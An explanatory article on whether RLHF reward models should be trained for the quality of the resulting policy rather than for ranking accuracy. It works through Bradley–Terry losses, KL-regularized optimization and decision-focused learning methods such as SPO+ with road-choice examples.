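# Should reward models be trained for policy quality rather than ranking accuracy?

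## How reward models are trained, used and scored

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems toward goals that people recognize more easily than they can define, such as helpfulness or tact. Developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, collect many such judgments, and fit a reward model that predicts them by giving each answer a numerical score. They then train the AI system to produce answers that score well. The method descends from preference-based reinforcement learning, which two research groups introduced independently in 2011 (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT.

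The policy is the language model being trained. For any prompt, it defines a probability distribution over possible responses. The reward model scores these responses. It stands in for the ground-truth reward, the score that the designers want to raise but usually cannot compute. Researchers mostly grade a reward model by how often it puts two responses in the right order. But its purpose is to produce a good policy, and better ordering does not always lead to a better policy. This is the reason for the proposal to train reward models for policy quality.

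*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) sets out the basic recipe in three steps, with figures for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions (about 10,000 examples). They then gather human preferences and train a reward model on them (33,000 prompts). Finally, they optimize the language model against the reward model (another 31,000 prompts).

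Splitting the work this way lets developers train the reward model with ordinary supervised learning and evaluate it on its own before any policy exists, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out. Operations researchers, who call this arrangement two-stage training, have long worried about evaluating a predictor on its own, because one that looks good by itself can still lead to poor decisions.

### From a preference to a loss

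*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the raw data. A student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests an apology, a short explanation and a new deadline. The other advises the student to say they were busy, and adds that professors have to deal with it. A human labeler picks the polite one. The dataset holds many thousands of these comparisons, each stored as a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response.

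To turn choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. They gave each item in a comparison a hidden positive strength, and set the probability that one item wins equal to its share of the two strengths. If the strength is e raised to the power of a score r, then for a prompt x and responses a and b the rule becomes:

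P(a preferred to b) = σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Zeng and colleagues derive the same formula another way. They suppose that a person perceives each response's score plus some random noise and picks the response with the higher total. If the noise has a Gumbel distribution, this gives exactly the same formula. People's choices then range from almost random when two scores are close to almost unanimous when they are far apart.

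The Bradley–Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the labeler actually made. If a is the chosen response and b the rejected one:

loss = −log σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) )

Training lowers the average loss over the dataset, which is the same as finding the scores that make the observed choices most likely. Suppose the labeler picked the polite email, and the reward model scores it 2.0 and the rude one 1.0. The gap of 1.0 gives the labeler's choice a predicted probability of 0.73, so the loss is 0.31. If the labeler had picked the rude email, the probability would have been 0.27 and the loss 1.31.

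Training on a pair continues after the reward model ranks the two responses correctly. Widening the gap between their scores from 1.0 to 3.0 cuts the loss from 0.31 to 0.05, so the parameters keep changing, though by less and less. Disagreement among labelers limits how wide the gap should get. If 73% of them prefer the polite email and 27% the rude one, the average loss is lowest at a gap of 1.0, and a reward model with a wider gap is overconfident and has a higher loss. The loss thus carries information about how much better one response is, at least insofar as people's disagreements reveal it.

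Preference data carry no information about absolute reward levels. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same preference probability as 2 and 1, so many reward functions fit the data equally well unless someone fixes the score of a reference response. And since labelers compare answers to the same prompt, the data do not show whether a 2.0 on one prompt means the same as a 2.0 on another.

In practice the reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of the response into a single number. To refine the training loss, Meta's Llama 2 team subtracted a margin from the gap between the two responses' scores, using a larger margin where labelers had expressed a stronger preference. The Llama 3 team dropped the margin after seeing diminishing improvements. Lambert writes that no single best practice has emerged from modifications like this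 one.

### From a score to a policy

With a reward model in hand, developers look for the policy π that maximizes

average reward of π − β × KL( π ‖ reference policy )

The reference policy is the model from which reinforcement learning starts. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's distribution has moved from it, and the coefficient β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty helps preserve what the model learned earlier. It also guards against overoptimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising during training while the ground-truth reward falls. Without the penalty, training would favor any response that the reward model overrates, however strange.

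This objective has an exact solution, which Zeng and colleagues derive from the economics of choice. The optimal policy's probability for each response is the reference policy's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. If the reference policy writes only the two emails, with equal probability, then with scores of 2.0 and 1.0 and β = 1, the optimal policy writes the polite one 73% of the time. This rises to 88% at β = 0.5 and above 99.99% at β = 0.1.

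Nobody can do this calculation for a real language model, because it requires listing every possible response. Developers instead use policy gradient methods, in which they sample responses from the current policy and score them with the reward model. They then adjust the policy's parameters to make responses that scored above average more probable and the others less probable. The common versions, PPO, RLOO and GRPO, differ mainly in how they estimate the average and how they limit the size of each update.

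A reward model can also be used without further training. In best-of-n, the developer samples n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. This shifts computation from training to use, since every answer takes n generations.

### Learned rewards alongside rules and tests

Many current training runs do not need a learned reward for much of the training, because a program can check a mathematical answer or run code against tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, notes that flattery cannot change the result of such a check. Programs mostly cannot check open-ended helpfulness in this way.

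*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the technical report on Nvidia's latest open models, describes a reinforcement learning setup that uses both kinds of reward. Nvidia sends each sample to a verifier or a reward model, depending on the task. A solution to a competitive programming problem earns a reward of 1 if it gets full credit on the tests and 0 otherwise. For chat, Nvidia trained a separate "alignment teacher", primarily by RLHF, on data that included newly collected preferences. It then distilled this teacher and specialists in other skills into the final Super model.

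The reward model for that teacher was generative, meaning a language model that judges responses by producing text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its own model family, states that the company dispensed with conventional scalar reward models altogether. For tasks that are hard to verify, it uses a generative reward model guided by rubrics, which it also trains with reinforcement learning.

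The Bradley–Terry model with its single score is no longer the only design in serious use, but some learned judge still seems necessary. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) varied the training prompts and the type of reward separately, and found that improvement on open-ended tasks required a reward model. With a verifier, progress on those tasks leveled off whatever the prompts. Training also optimizes the policy against a generative judge's verdicts, so this kind of judge too can agree with people about pairs of answers and still produce a disappointing policy.

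### Loss, metric and goal

Discussions of reward model quality often confuse the loss that trains the model, the metric developers use to choose among finished models, and the goal that both are supposed to serve. The loss is the Bradley–Terry likelihood. The metric is usually ranking accuracy, the share of response pairs that the reward model orders the same way as the ground-truth reward or, in practice, the labels that stand in for it. The goal is a high average ground-truth reward for the policy at the end of training.

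Benchmarks vary the metric a little. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly tests whether the reward model gives the highest score to the one correct response out of four, so random guessing earns 25% instead of the 50% it would earn on pairs. Only the order of the scores still counts.

The two emails illustrate what a ranking leaves out. In the table below, the polite email is truly better, and best-of-2 chooses between one copy of each email. The optimal policy is calculated with β = 0.5 from a starting policy that gives both emails equal probability.

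| Scores (polite, rude) | Right order? | Bradley–Terry loss | Best-of-2 keeps | Optimal policy writes the polite one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, 1.0 | yes | 0.05 | polite | 99.8% |
| 2.0, 1.0 | yes | 0.31 | polite | 88% |
| 1.01, 1.00 | yes | 0.69 | polite | 50.5% |
| 1.0, 2.0 | no | 1.31 | rude | 12% |

The top three rows all have perfect accuracy and the same best-of-2 result, but their losses differ, and so do the policies that reinforcement learning produces. A reward model can therefore be as good as any other for one optimizer and nearly useless for another. Part of the difference is scale, which developers can correct by normalizing the scores or changing β. These corrections don't help when the gaps are wide between some responses and tiny between others that matter just as much. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat reward variance,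 the spread of scores over the policy's likely responses, as a separate measure of quality.

The likelihood does depend on the gaps between scores, but it is not the goal either, because neither the training loss nor the metric accounts for how much a mistake reduces the reward. For example, a prompt might have three possible responses, A, B and C, worth 10, 9 and 0 points by the ground-truth reward. Reward model X wrongly ranks B above A, and reward model Y wrongly ranks C above B. Each makes only that mistake, so each gets two of the three pairs right. If we draw two different responses at random and keep the one the model scores higher, X loses 1 point when the pair is A and B, and Y loses 9 when it is B and C. Averaged over the three possible pairs, X loses a third of a point and Y loses 3.

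If developers then switch to a policy that never writes C, Y's mistake no longer matters but X's still does, so Y becomes the better reward model even though its scores haven't changed. Detecting this requires information about the policy as well as the reward model. Benchmark pairs, however, typically come from sources other than the policy that developers are about to train. The responses in RewardBench 2, for example, come from 20 models and some human writers. Razin and colleagues warn that accuracy on such pairs may be misleading when the policy's own responses look very different.

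### The question, and the price of one data point

The question can be stated more exactly in terms of policy regret. This is the difference in ground-truth value between a policy trained on the ground-truth reward and one trained on the reward model, with the same reference policy, optimizer and β. The question is whether, with the same preference data, aiming for low policy regret produces a better policy than aiming for low Bradley–Terry loss or high ranking accuracy. Developers could act on the answer by changing the training loss, or by changing only the test they use to choose among finished reward models. Evidence for one change does not necessarily support the other.

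The choice between training for ranking accuracy and training for policy quality matters only because reward models are imperfect. A model that matched the ground-truth reward up to a constant for each prompt would rank every pair correctly and have zero regret. If people chose as Bradley and Terry assumed, it would also minimize the expected loss. In practice, data are limited and a reward model may be unable to represent what people want. Some errors are then unavoidable, and the best model by one criterion may not be the best by another, so it matters which errors a training method leaves.

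Measuring the regret of one reward model takes a full policy training run, which is partly why benchmarks exist. Malik and colleagues could compare 113 reward models by best-of-16 because they needed to generate the candidate responses only once and could then rescore them with each model. They tested only 17 with PPO, which needs a separate training run for each reward model. *Where and What to Reward?* used small runs, on single-turn answers without extended reasoning, and even these took about 20 to 27 GPU-hours each. At that rate, 113 runs would take between 2,300 and 3,100 GPU-hours, not counting repeats to check whether a difference came from luck or a badly chosen setting. A training loss that measured regret directly would take even more compute, because it would need a new policy after every adjustment to the reward model, so using such a loss requires a shortcut.

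The other obstacle is that the ground-truth reward is, by assumption, unavailable. Researchers commonly report win rates, the share of comparisons in which human raters or a judge model prefer the new policy's answer. But human raters are slow, and a judge model is another learned approximation of human preferences. Many experiments therefore use another reward model as the ground truth. This makes it possible to compute regret, but the result might not hold for people.

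## Losses that score a prediction by the decision it causes

In operations research, two-stage training is part of a setup called predict-then-optimize. A model first predicts unknown quantities, such as travel times or prices. An optimizer then treats the predictions as correct and computes the best decision. For example, a delivery company might predict the travel time on every road from the weather and the hour, then use a program to find the quickest route. RLHF has the same structure, with the reward model's scores as the predictions and the policy as the decision.

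Companies usually train the predictor to minimize squared error, the sum of squared differences between predicted and true values, without using the route-finding program. *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017) proposed scoring a prediction by how much worse the resulting decision is than the best possible one, and showed how to train on that score.

### The decision loss

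Let c be the list of true costs, ĉ the predicted costs, and w a decision, written as the amount used of each option. The total cost c·w is each cost times the amount used, added up. Let w\*(c) be the cheapest decision that the constraints allow when the costs are c. The optimizer sees only the prediction, so it returns w\*(ĉ), but the company pays the true costs. The decision loss is the difference this makes:

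decision loss = c·w\*(ĉ) − c·w\*(c)

The first term is the true cost of the decision taken, and the second is the lowest cost possible with perfect knowledge, so the loss is never negative. Elmachtoub and Grigas named it the SPO loss, after the title of their paper, and many later papers call it regret. Policy regret applies the same idea to a policy instead of a route.

Suppose a dispatcher must send a van by road A, which will take 10 minutes, or road B, which will take 12. Forecast P gives 11.2 minutes for A and 10.8 for B. Each number is off by 1.2, so the total squared error is 2.88. But B looks quicker, so a dispatcher who trusts P sends the van that way and loses 2 minutes. Forecast Q gives 20 minutes for A and 30 for B. Its total squared error is 424, yet the dispatcher who uses it chooses road A and loses no time.

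Accuracy still limits how bad a decision can be. The tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) shows that the decision loss can't exceed the size of the prediction error times the greatest distance between two allowed decisions. For any forecast with P's squared error, this caps the loss at 2.4 minutes. For Q the cap is about 29 minutes, although the actual loss is zero. A perfect forecast always gives a perfect decision, but many poor forecasts do too. For example, doubling every predicted time doesn't change which road is quickest.

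With training data from many days, the two criteria can produce very different models. Elmachtoub and Grigas illustrate this with 20 data points for a choice between two roads, where each road's cost is a curved function of one feature. They fit one straight line per road. The least-squares lines stay close to the data but cross in the wrong place, so they lead to the wrong road for a range of feature values. The lines fitted to the decision loss lie far from the data but lead to the right road at every data point. So does any other pair of lines that crosses between 0.8 and 0.9 on the feature's scale and has the correct road cheaper on each side of the crossing.

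In these examples the total cost is linear in the unknown costs, so the average cost of a decision depends only on their averages. A predictor that gets every average right therefore leads to the best possible decisions. This isn't true of the newsvendor problem, which Liu discusses, where a seller must order stock before knowing demand. If each item costs 1 to buy and each missed sale costs 4, the best order is the 75th percentile of demand, so a perfect forecast of average demand isn't enough to determine the best order.

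### Why gradient descent has nothing to follow

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, in which a program computes how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the loss, then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers it. For the decision loss, the program must compute how the parameters affect the forecast, how the forecast affects the decision, and how the decision affects the loss, and the second of these steps is the problem.

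If we vary only forecast P's predicted time for road A, the dispatcher takes B for any prediction above 10.8 minutes, with a loss of 2, and A for any prediction below it, with a loss of 0. Lowering the prediction from 11.2 to 11.1 moves it in the right direction, but the loss stays at 2 and the gradient is zero. The loss changes only at 10.8, where it drops abruptly and the gradient doesn't exist.

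Larger problems behave the same way. When costs and constraints are linear, the best decision can always be found at one of the finitely many corners of the set of allowed decisions. The optimizer therefore turns a continuous range of forecasts into a finite list of decisions, as Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023) explain in their survey *Decision-Focused Learning*. Averaging over uncertain true costs doesn't smooth out the steps, because a small change in the forecast still leaves the decision unchanged. Liu proves that the gradient of the expected loss with respect to the prediction is also zero almost everywhere.

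The decision loss is hard to minimize with other search methods too. Elmachtoub and Grigas show that ordinary two-way classification is a special case in which the decision loss is the number of misclassified examples, and minimizing that number is computationally intractable in many settings. They also show that if every predicted cost is zero, all decisions look equally good, so a definition that resolved ties favorably would give this useless forecast a perfect score. Their definition therefore resolves ties in the worst way for the predictor.

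A replacement loss needs a slope, but a slope alone is not enough. *Decision-Focused Learning without Differentiable Optimization* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) considers a loss that subtracts the predicted cost of the worse option from that of the better one. Minimizing this difference leads to the right choice, but it also pushes the better option's predicted cost toward minus infinity and the worse option's toward plus infinity, because the difference has no lower bound.

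### SPO+: a convex upper bound

Elmachtoub and Grigas replace the decision loss with a surrogate loss called SPO+. SPO+ is never lower than the decision loss, so driving it to zero also drives the decision loss to zero. It is also a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the prediction, so it has no false minimum in which training could get stuck.

The derivation starts by rewriting the decision loss without changing it. Let z\*(c) stand for the lowest total cost under c, so that z\*(ĉ) is the lowest predicted cost. Any decision the optimizer returns has exactly this predicted cost. We can therefore subtract α times the predicted cost and add back α·z\*(ĉ), for any number α:

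decision loss = max over the optimizer's choices w of [ c·w − α ĉ·w ] + α z\*(ĉ) − z\*(c)

The maximum matters only when several decisions tie. Three changes follow, each of which can raise the value but never lower it.

1. Take the maximum over all allowed decisions instead of only those the optimizer would choose, and pick the α that gives the lowest result. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove by Lagrangian duality that this step loses nothing.
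2. Fix α at 2 instead of searching for the best value. A larger α would give a tighter bound, but multiplying all predictions by a constant has the same effect, and the predictor can learn to do that itself.
3. Replace z\*(ĉ), the lowest predicted cost, with ĉ·w\*(c), the predicted cost of the decision that is truly best. The two are equal when the forecast leads to the right decision. The replacement is necessary because z\*(ĉ) curves the wrong way and would spoil convexity.

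The result is

SPO+ = max over allowed w of [ (c − 2ĉ)·w ] + 2ĉ·w\*(c) − z\*(c)

The table applies these steps to three forecasts. Forecast R is 10.9 minutes for A and 11.1 for B, which leads to the correct road by only 0.2 minutes.

| | P (11.2, 10.8) | Q (20, 30) | R (10.9, 11.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 2.88 | 424 | 1.62 |
| Decision loss | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| After step 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
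| After step 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.6 |
| After step 3 (SPO+) | 2.8 | 0 | 1.6 |

With two roads, SPO+ simplifies to the larger of 2 − 2g and zero, where g is the number of minutes by which the forecast puts A ahead of B. It reaches zero when the predicted lead is 1 minute, half of the true lead, and stays there for any larger predicted lead. This is why Q gets a perfect score and the far more accurate R does not. Elmachtoub and Grigas show that in the classification case SPO+ is the hinge loss, which support vector machines use to train classifiers to be right by a margin.

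The slope of SPO+ is also easy to compute. At its corners a convex function has no single slope, but a subgradient, the slope of any line that touches the function there and otherwise stays below it, serves the same purpose. One subgradient of SPO+ is

2 ( w\*(c) − w\*(2ĉ − c) )

To compute it, a program solves the original problem with the modified costs 2ĉ − c and compares the answer with the best decision under the true costs. For P, the modified times are 12.4 and 9.6, so the solver returns road B, but the best choice is A. The subgradient is +2 for A's predicted time and −2 for B's. If we adjust the forecast directly with a step size of 0.1, each step takes 0.2 minutes off A and adds 0.2 to B. After two steps the forecast is 10.8 and 11.2, and the dispatcher takes road A. After four steps it is 10.4 and 11.6, the loss is zero, and training stops.

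Minimizing an upper bound on a loss does not always minimize the loss itself. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that the forecast with the lowest expected SPO+ also has the lowest expected decision loss, a property known as Fisher consistency, under four conditions: the true costs have a continuous distribution with positive density everywhere, the distribution is symmetric about its mean, the mean costs have a single best decision, and there is more than one decision to choose from. The best prediction under SPO+ is then the mean. The proof also assumes unlimited data and a predictor flexible enough to represent any relationship.

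Training on SPO+ can lead to the wrong decision when outcomes are not distributed symmetrically around their average. Suppose that road B is faster by 1 minute on 60% of days, road A is faster by 10 minutes on the other 40%, and nothing in the data distinguishes the days. Compared with taking the faster road each day, always taking A loses an average of 0.6 minutes a day, and always taking B loses 4. Average SPO+ is lowest, at 4.4, when the forecast puts B ahead by half a minute. A forecast of the true average, which puts A ahead by 3.4 minutes, scores 5.96. Training on SPO+ would therefore send the van down B, while least squares would find the true average and choose A.

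Least squares leads to the best decisions even without a symmetry condition, provided that the mean costs have a single best decision. Elmachtoub and Grigas acknowledge that theory alone favors neither loss in this idealized setting. Any advantage for SPO+ must come from misspecification or another departure from that setting.

Liu and Grigas (2021), in *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method*, made the consistency result quantitative. They bounded how far a predictor's decision loss can be from the best possible, given how far its SPO+ loss is from the best possible, so the guarantee also covers predictors that only nearly minimize SPO+. SPO+ remains a standard choice. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) uses it because the decision loss itself is too hard to optimize.

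### Differentiating through a smoothed optimizer

Another approach keeps the decision loss and changes the optimizer so that its decisions vary gradually with the forecast. If the cost function is strictly convex, the best decision usually does this already. The decision generally has no explicit formula, but it must satisfy a set of equations, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. Differentiating these equations gives a linear system whose solution is the rate at which the decision changes with the forecast, which is needed to train the predictor by gradient descent. In 2017, Donti, Amos and Kolter used this method to train predictors through convex problems, mainly quadratic ones.

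Linear problems need smoothing first. According to the survey by Mandi and colleagues, Wilder, Dilkina and Tambe (2019) add a small quadratic term to the objective during training and remove it when the predictor goes into use. For the two roads, the optimizer would minimize

ĉ·w + μ ( w_A² + w_B² )

where w_A and w_B are the shares of the two roads and add up to one. The quadratic term makes it costly to put everything on one road. The solution gives road A a share of 1/2 + g/(4μ), cut off at 0 and 1. With μ = 1, forecast P gives A a share of 40%, and the loss is 1.2 minutes. Raising the predicted lead of A by 0.1 minutes now lowers the loss by 0.05, so gradient descent has a direction.

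This slope exists only within a limited range. If the forecast puts B ahead by more than 2 minutes, A's share is zero and the gradient vanishes again, just when the forecast most needs correcting. A larger μ widens this range, but it also trains the predictor for a more evenly split decision than the one the optimizer will make. The smoothed loss also isn't convex, because it is flat, then sloping, then flat again.

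Other smoothing terms work similarly. An entropy term, for example, turns the choice of the best item into a softmax, in which each item's share rises gradually with its score. The KL penalty in RLHF already smooths the policy this way, and its coefficient β corresponds to μ.

Wilder and colleagues handle problems with whole-number decisions, such as which items to pack, by first allowing fractions and then smoothing the result. Researchers can also differentiate through every step of an iterative solver. According to the survey, this method, called unrolling, takes a lot of memory and computation when the solver needs many iterations.

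### Random perturbation and score-function gradients

Noise can smooth the decision without changing the optimizer. We add random amounts to the forecast, solve the problem, repeat this many times and average the results. Each run still ends with one road, but the share of runs that end with road A varies smoothly with the forecast.

If the noise has a Gumbel distribution with a scale of 1 minute, that share is σ(g), the function the Bradley–Terry model applies to a gap between scores. Forecast P then leads to A in 40% of runs, with an average loss of 1.2 minutes. A forecast that puts B ahead by 3 minutes still leads to A in about 5% of runs. The slope there is small, whereas with the quadratic term it was zero.

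To estimate the slope, we don't need to look inside the solver. With noise η drawn from a standard normal distribution and scaled by ε, the gradient of the average loss is

average of [ loss(ĉ + εη) × η / ε ]

The program runs the solver on many noisy forecasts and checks which directions of noise tend to come with higher losses. This is a score-function gradient, and policy gradient methods use the same principle with sampled responses in place of noisy forecasts. In their survey, Mandi and colleagues credit Berthet and colleagues (2020) with a method that estimates the slope of the decision using a formula of the same form. They also note that less noise keeps the smoothed problem closer to the real one but makes the gradient estimates more erratic.

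A variant from Pogančić and colleagues (2020) needs less computation because it solves the problem only twice. It computes the decision for the original forecast, then again after nudging the forecast by δ times the gradient of the loss with respect to the decision, which here is the list of true costs. The difference between the two decisions serves as the gradient. For P with δ = 1, the nudged times are 21.2 and 22.8. The decision switches from B to A, so gradient descent lowers A's predicted time and raises B's. With δ = 0.1, the decision stays the same and the gradient is zero, so δ has to suit the problem. A related method, implicit maximum likelihood estimation (I-MLE), adds random noise to both the original and nudged forecasts.

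SPO+ and these perturbation methods call a solver repeatedly during training, which becomes slow on large problems. *Scaling Decision-Focused Learning to Large Problems with Lagrangian Decomposition* (Eilles-Chan Way, Percot and colleagues, 2026) combines SPO+ and I-MLE with a technique that splits a large problem into smaller linked ones. It reports results on instances with up to eight times as many variables as is typical in related work.

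### Learning the loss itself

Shah and colleagues proposed locally optimized decision losses (LODLs) to avoid designing a new surrogate for every problem. Before training the predictor, they add random noise to each training example's true values to create many imaginary forecasts, solve the problem for each forecast and record the decision loss. They then fit a simple convex function to each example's results. The predictor trains on these fitted functions alone, without a solver.

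The simplest of these functions is a squared error with a separate weight for each predicted quantity, so that mistakes count for more where they affect the decision. Another version gives overestimates and underestimates different weights. This suits the two-road example, because only overestimating A's time can change the decision. A third includes products of errors, to capture cases where two mistakes do more harm together than separately.

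These losses depend on where the imaginary forecasts fall. If the noise on each road stays below 1 minute, A never looks slower than B, so every recorded loss is zero, except possibly in a tie, and there is nothing to learn from. Shah and colleagues assume that the trained predictor will end up somewhere near the true values. When they checked this on a web advertising task, good decisions were associated with how well the learned loss fit the forecasts the trained predictor actually made, but not with how well it fit the randomly generated ones. A learned loss has to be accurate for the forecasts that training leads the predictor to make, and no one knows in advance where those will fall.

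The method also calls the solver before training the predictor rather than during it. In that task, Shah and colleagues used 5,000 imaginary forecasts per LODL and trained the predictor for 500 steps, so the preparation took far more solver calls than solving once per step would have. But the calls are independent, so many processors can share them. With more than 20 processor cores, the procedure could take less time than training through the optimizer. Other predictors can also reuse the fitted losses.

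### Decisions as items to rank

*Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Bucarey and colleagues, 2022), which shares its main title with the survey but is a different paper, treats the task as ranking. Any forecast ranks all allowed decisions from best to worst. The decision loss is zero if the truly best decision comes first, even if the rest of the order is wrong. Most problems have far too many decisions to list, so Mandi and colleagues work with a pool of them. They start with the best decision for each training example and add more as training proceeds.

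They test four kinds of loss over this pool. The table shows each one applied to the two roads, leaving out constant factors for the size of the pool.

| Loss | What it measures | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | Squared error in the predicted total cost of each decision | 2.88 | 424 |
| Pairwise (no margin) | How far the best decision falls behind each of the others in predicted cost | 0.4 | 0 |
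| Pairwise difference | Squared error in the predicted cost gap between decisions | 5.76 | 64 |
| Listwise (temperature 1) | Mismatch between the true and predicted softmax shares of the decisions | 0.87 | 1.19 |

Only the pairwise loss gives a better score to Q, the forecast that leads to the right road. The other three penalize Q because it exaggerates the gap or the times themselves. A loss computed over decisions therefore doesn't necessarily measure decision quality. Without a margin, the pairwise loss also gives zero, the best possible score, to a forecast that makes all decisions look equal. Mandi and colleagues' general formula avoids this by requiring the best decision to lead by a set amount.

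The Bradley–Terry loss is similar to this pairwise loss, but smooth. Mandi and colleagues compare the best decision in the pool with each of the others, whereas preference data usually contain whichever pairs of responses the labelers happened to see.

The pool also saves computing time, because the losses use only decisions already in it and the solver runs only to add new ones. When Mandi and colleagues ran the solver on 10% of the training examples instead of all of them, each pass through the data in an energy scheduling task took about 30 seconds instead of 110, and the decision loss under the pairwise version stayed almost the same.

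### What each method requires

| Method | Data | Solver calls | Type of solver and problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPO+ | True costs | One per example beforehand, then one per example at each update | Any solver; objective linear in the predictions |
| Smoothed optimizer | True costs, or another way to score decisions | One per example at each update, plus its derivative | Differentiable solver; smooth convex problem, or one relaxed into that form |
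| Random perturbation | True costs, or another way to score decisions | Two or more per example at each update | Any solver; objective linear in the predictions |
| LODL | True costs | Many per example beforehand, none afterwards | Any solver; any objective |
| Ranking over a pool | True costs | One per example beforehand, then only for a chosen share | Any solver; objective differentiable in the predictions |

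The data requirement is the hardest to get around. Faster solvers and shared computation can reduce the other difficulties, but a dispatcher who sent the van down road B knows how long B took and can only guess about A. SPO+, LODL and the ranking losses need both times. Mandi and colleagues point out in their survey that the smoothed and perturbed optimizers work with any differentiable loss on the decision, so they can learn from records of good decisions even when the true costs are missing. Preference labels don't contain true costs either, which is an obstacle to using these losses for reward models.

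Training on decisions also affects the predictions. *DFF* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared predicted costs on a shortest-path problem. Least squares gave predictions distributed much like the true costs, while predictions from SPO+, a perturbation method and a listwise ranking loss deviated strongly from the true costs. This is a problem if the predictions are also used for something besides the decision, such as telling a customer when the van will arrive.

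Yang and colleagues' remedy is to train an accurate predictor first and then allow only limited corrections to its predictions. A small network, trained on the decision loss or a surrogate for it, learns to multiply each prediction by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where the user chooses ε. With ε at 5%, forecast P could become 10.64 minutes for A and 11.34 for B. The van would then take the right road, and both numbers would still be plausible travel times.

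## When training for decisions beats training for accuracy

Elmachtoub and Grigas tested when the decision loss helps by using SPO+ on simulated problems in which they controlled the misspecification, meaning how far the true relationship was from anything the predictor could represent. SPO+ usually led to the best decisions when the misspecification was large, but it had no advantage over least squares when the predictor was nearly right. According to later theory, which explains this pattern, training for accuracy is better when the model is correct and data is plentiful.

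### Varying how wrong the predictor is

In the shortest-path test, a traveler crosses a 5-by-5 grid of points, connected by 40 edges, from one corner to the opposite one. The cost of each edge depends on five random features. To compute it, Elmachtoub and Grigas took a scaled sum of some of the features, added 3, raised the result to a power (the degree) and added 1. In half of the settings, they also multiplied each cost by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5.

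They trained linear predictors with SPO+, least squares and absolute error. A linear predictor can match the true costs only at degree 1, where raising the scaled sum from 0 to 1 raises the cost from 4 to 5. At degree 8, the same change raises it from about 6,600 to 65,500. They also trained random forests, which average many decision trees and can fit curves but need more data. They trained each method on 100, 1,000 or 5,000 examples and repeated each setting 50 times. They scored each method by the extra cost of its chosen paths on 10,000 new examples, as a share of the lowest possible cost.

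At degrees 1 and 2, the three linear methods performed about equally well, with least squares slightly ahead when the costs were noisy. At higher degrees, SPO+ was generally the best, although random forests matched it with 5,000 examples. Enough data and a flexible predictor could therefore replace the decision loss. With 1,000 examples, the forests were well behind SPO+ even at the highest degrees.

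Only part of the gap between SPO+ and least squares came from training for the decision. At high degrees, a few edges have enormous costs, and squared error gives these outliers great weight. With 1,000 examples and a degree of 6 or 8, absolute error also beat least squares, although it does not take the decision into account either.

In the runs with 100 and 1,000 examples, Elmachtoub and Grigas used the decision loss on held-out data to choose how strongly to penalize large coefficients in each linear predictor, including the one trained with least squares. SPO+ therefore had its advantage in those runs over a least-squares predictor that was also tuned using the decision loss.

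In the second test, the predictor forecast the returns of 50 assets, and the optimizer picked the portfolio with the highest predicted return within a risk limit. The pattern was similar, but SPO+ showed a clear advantage only at higher degrees, up to 16.

In their survey, Mandi and colleagues compare two-stage training with ten decision-focused methods on a benchmark of seven problems that includes both tests. The others include finding routes across maps from the video game Warcraft II, scheduling machines around electricity prices, and packing the most valuable items into a limited space. Five of the seven use a linear predictor. For the shortest-path problem, Mandi and colleagues explain that a more complex network could predict better, but that they wanted to test the methods on imperfect predictions. That is reasonable for comparing decision-focused methods with each other, but it means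 the benchmark can't show how often these methods would beat two-stage training with a more flexible predictor.

Two-stage training does as well as decision-focused training on some tasks. The survey describes a 2021 study in which Mandi, Canoy and colleagues predicted which roads delivery drivers would prefer. Decision-focused training brought no advantage, which they attributed to having fewer than 200 training examples. Elmachtoub and Grigas likewise suspected that SPO+ could overfit when data were noisy and scarce.

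### Why a wrong model reverses the order

Suppose that rain slows one of the roads in the two-road problem. Road A takes 20 minutes plus the square of the rainfall in millimeters, and road B always takes 29 minutes. Rainfall is spread evenly between 0 and 6 millimeters. The van should switch from A to B when rainfall reaches 3 millimeters.

If the predictor for A's time must be a straight line, least squares gives 14 + 6 × rainfall even with unlimited data. This line reaches 29 minutes at 2.5 millimeters instead of the correct 3, so the van switches too early, which adds an average of 7 seconds per trip. The line 11 + 6 × rainfall has more than twice the mean squared error (16.2 instead of 7.2), but it reaches 29 minutes at 3 millimeters. Training on the decision loss would find this line or another that reaches 29 minutes at the same point.

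A wrong model does not always lead to wrong decisions. If road B took 21.6 minutes, the least-squares line and the true curve would both reach that time at about 1.27 millimeters of rain, so a driver using the line would switch roads when they should. Misspecification matters when it causes errors near the point where the decision changes.

Now suppose A's time really is a straight line, 20 + 3 × rainfall, plus random variation from traffic. Both methods eventually find the switching point of 3 millimeters, but least squares finds it faster because every day helps locate the line. With the decision loss, most days don't help locate the exact switching point. Rules that switch at 3.0 and at 3.2 millimeters choose the same road except when rainfall is between those values, which happens on about 3 days in 100. On those days A is slower by only 0.3 minutes on average, which is easily lost in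 the variation from traffic.

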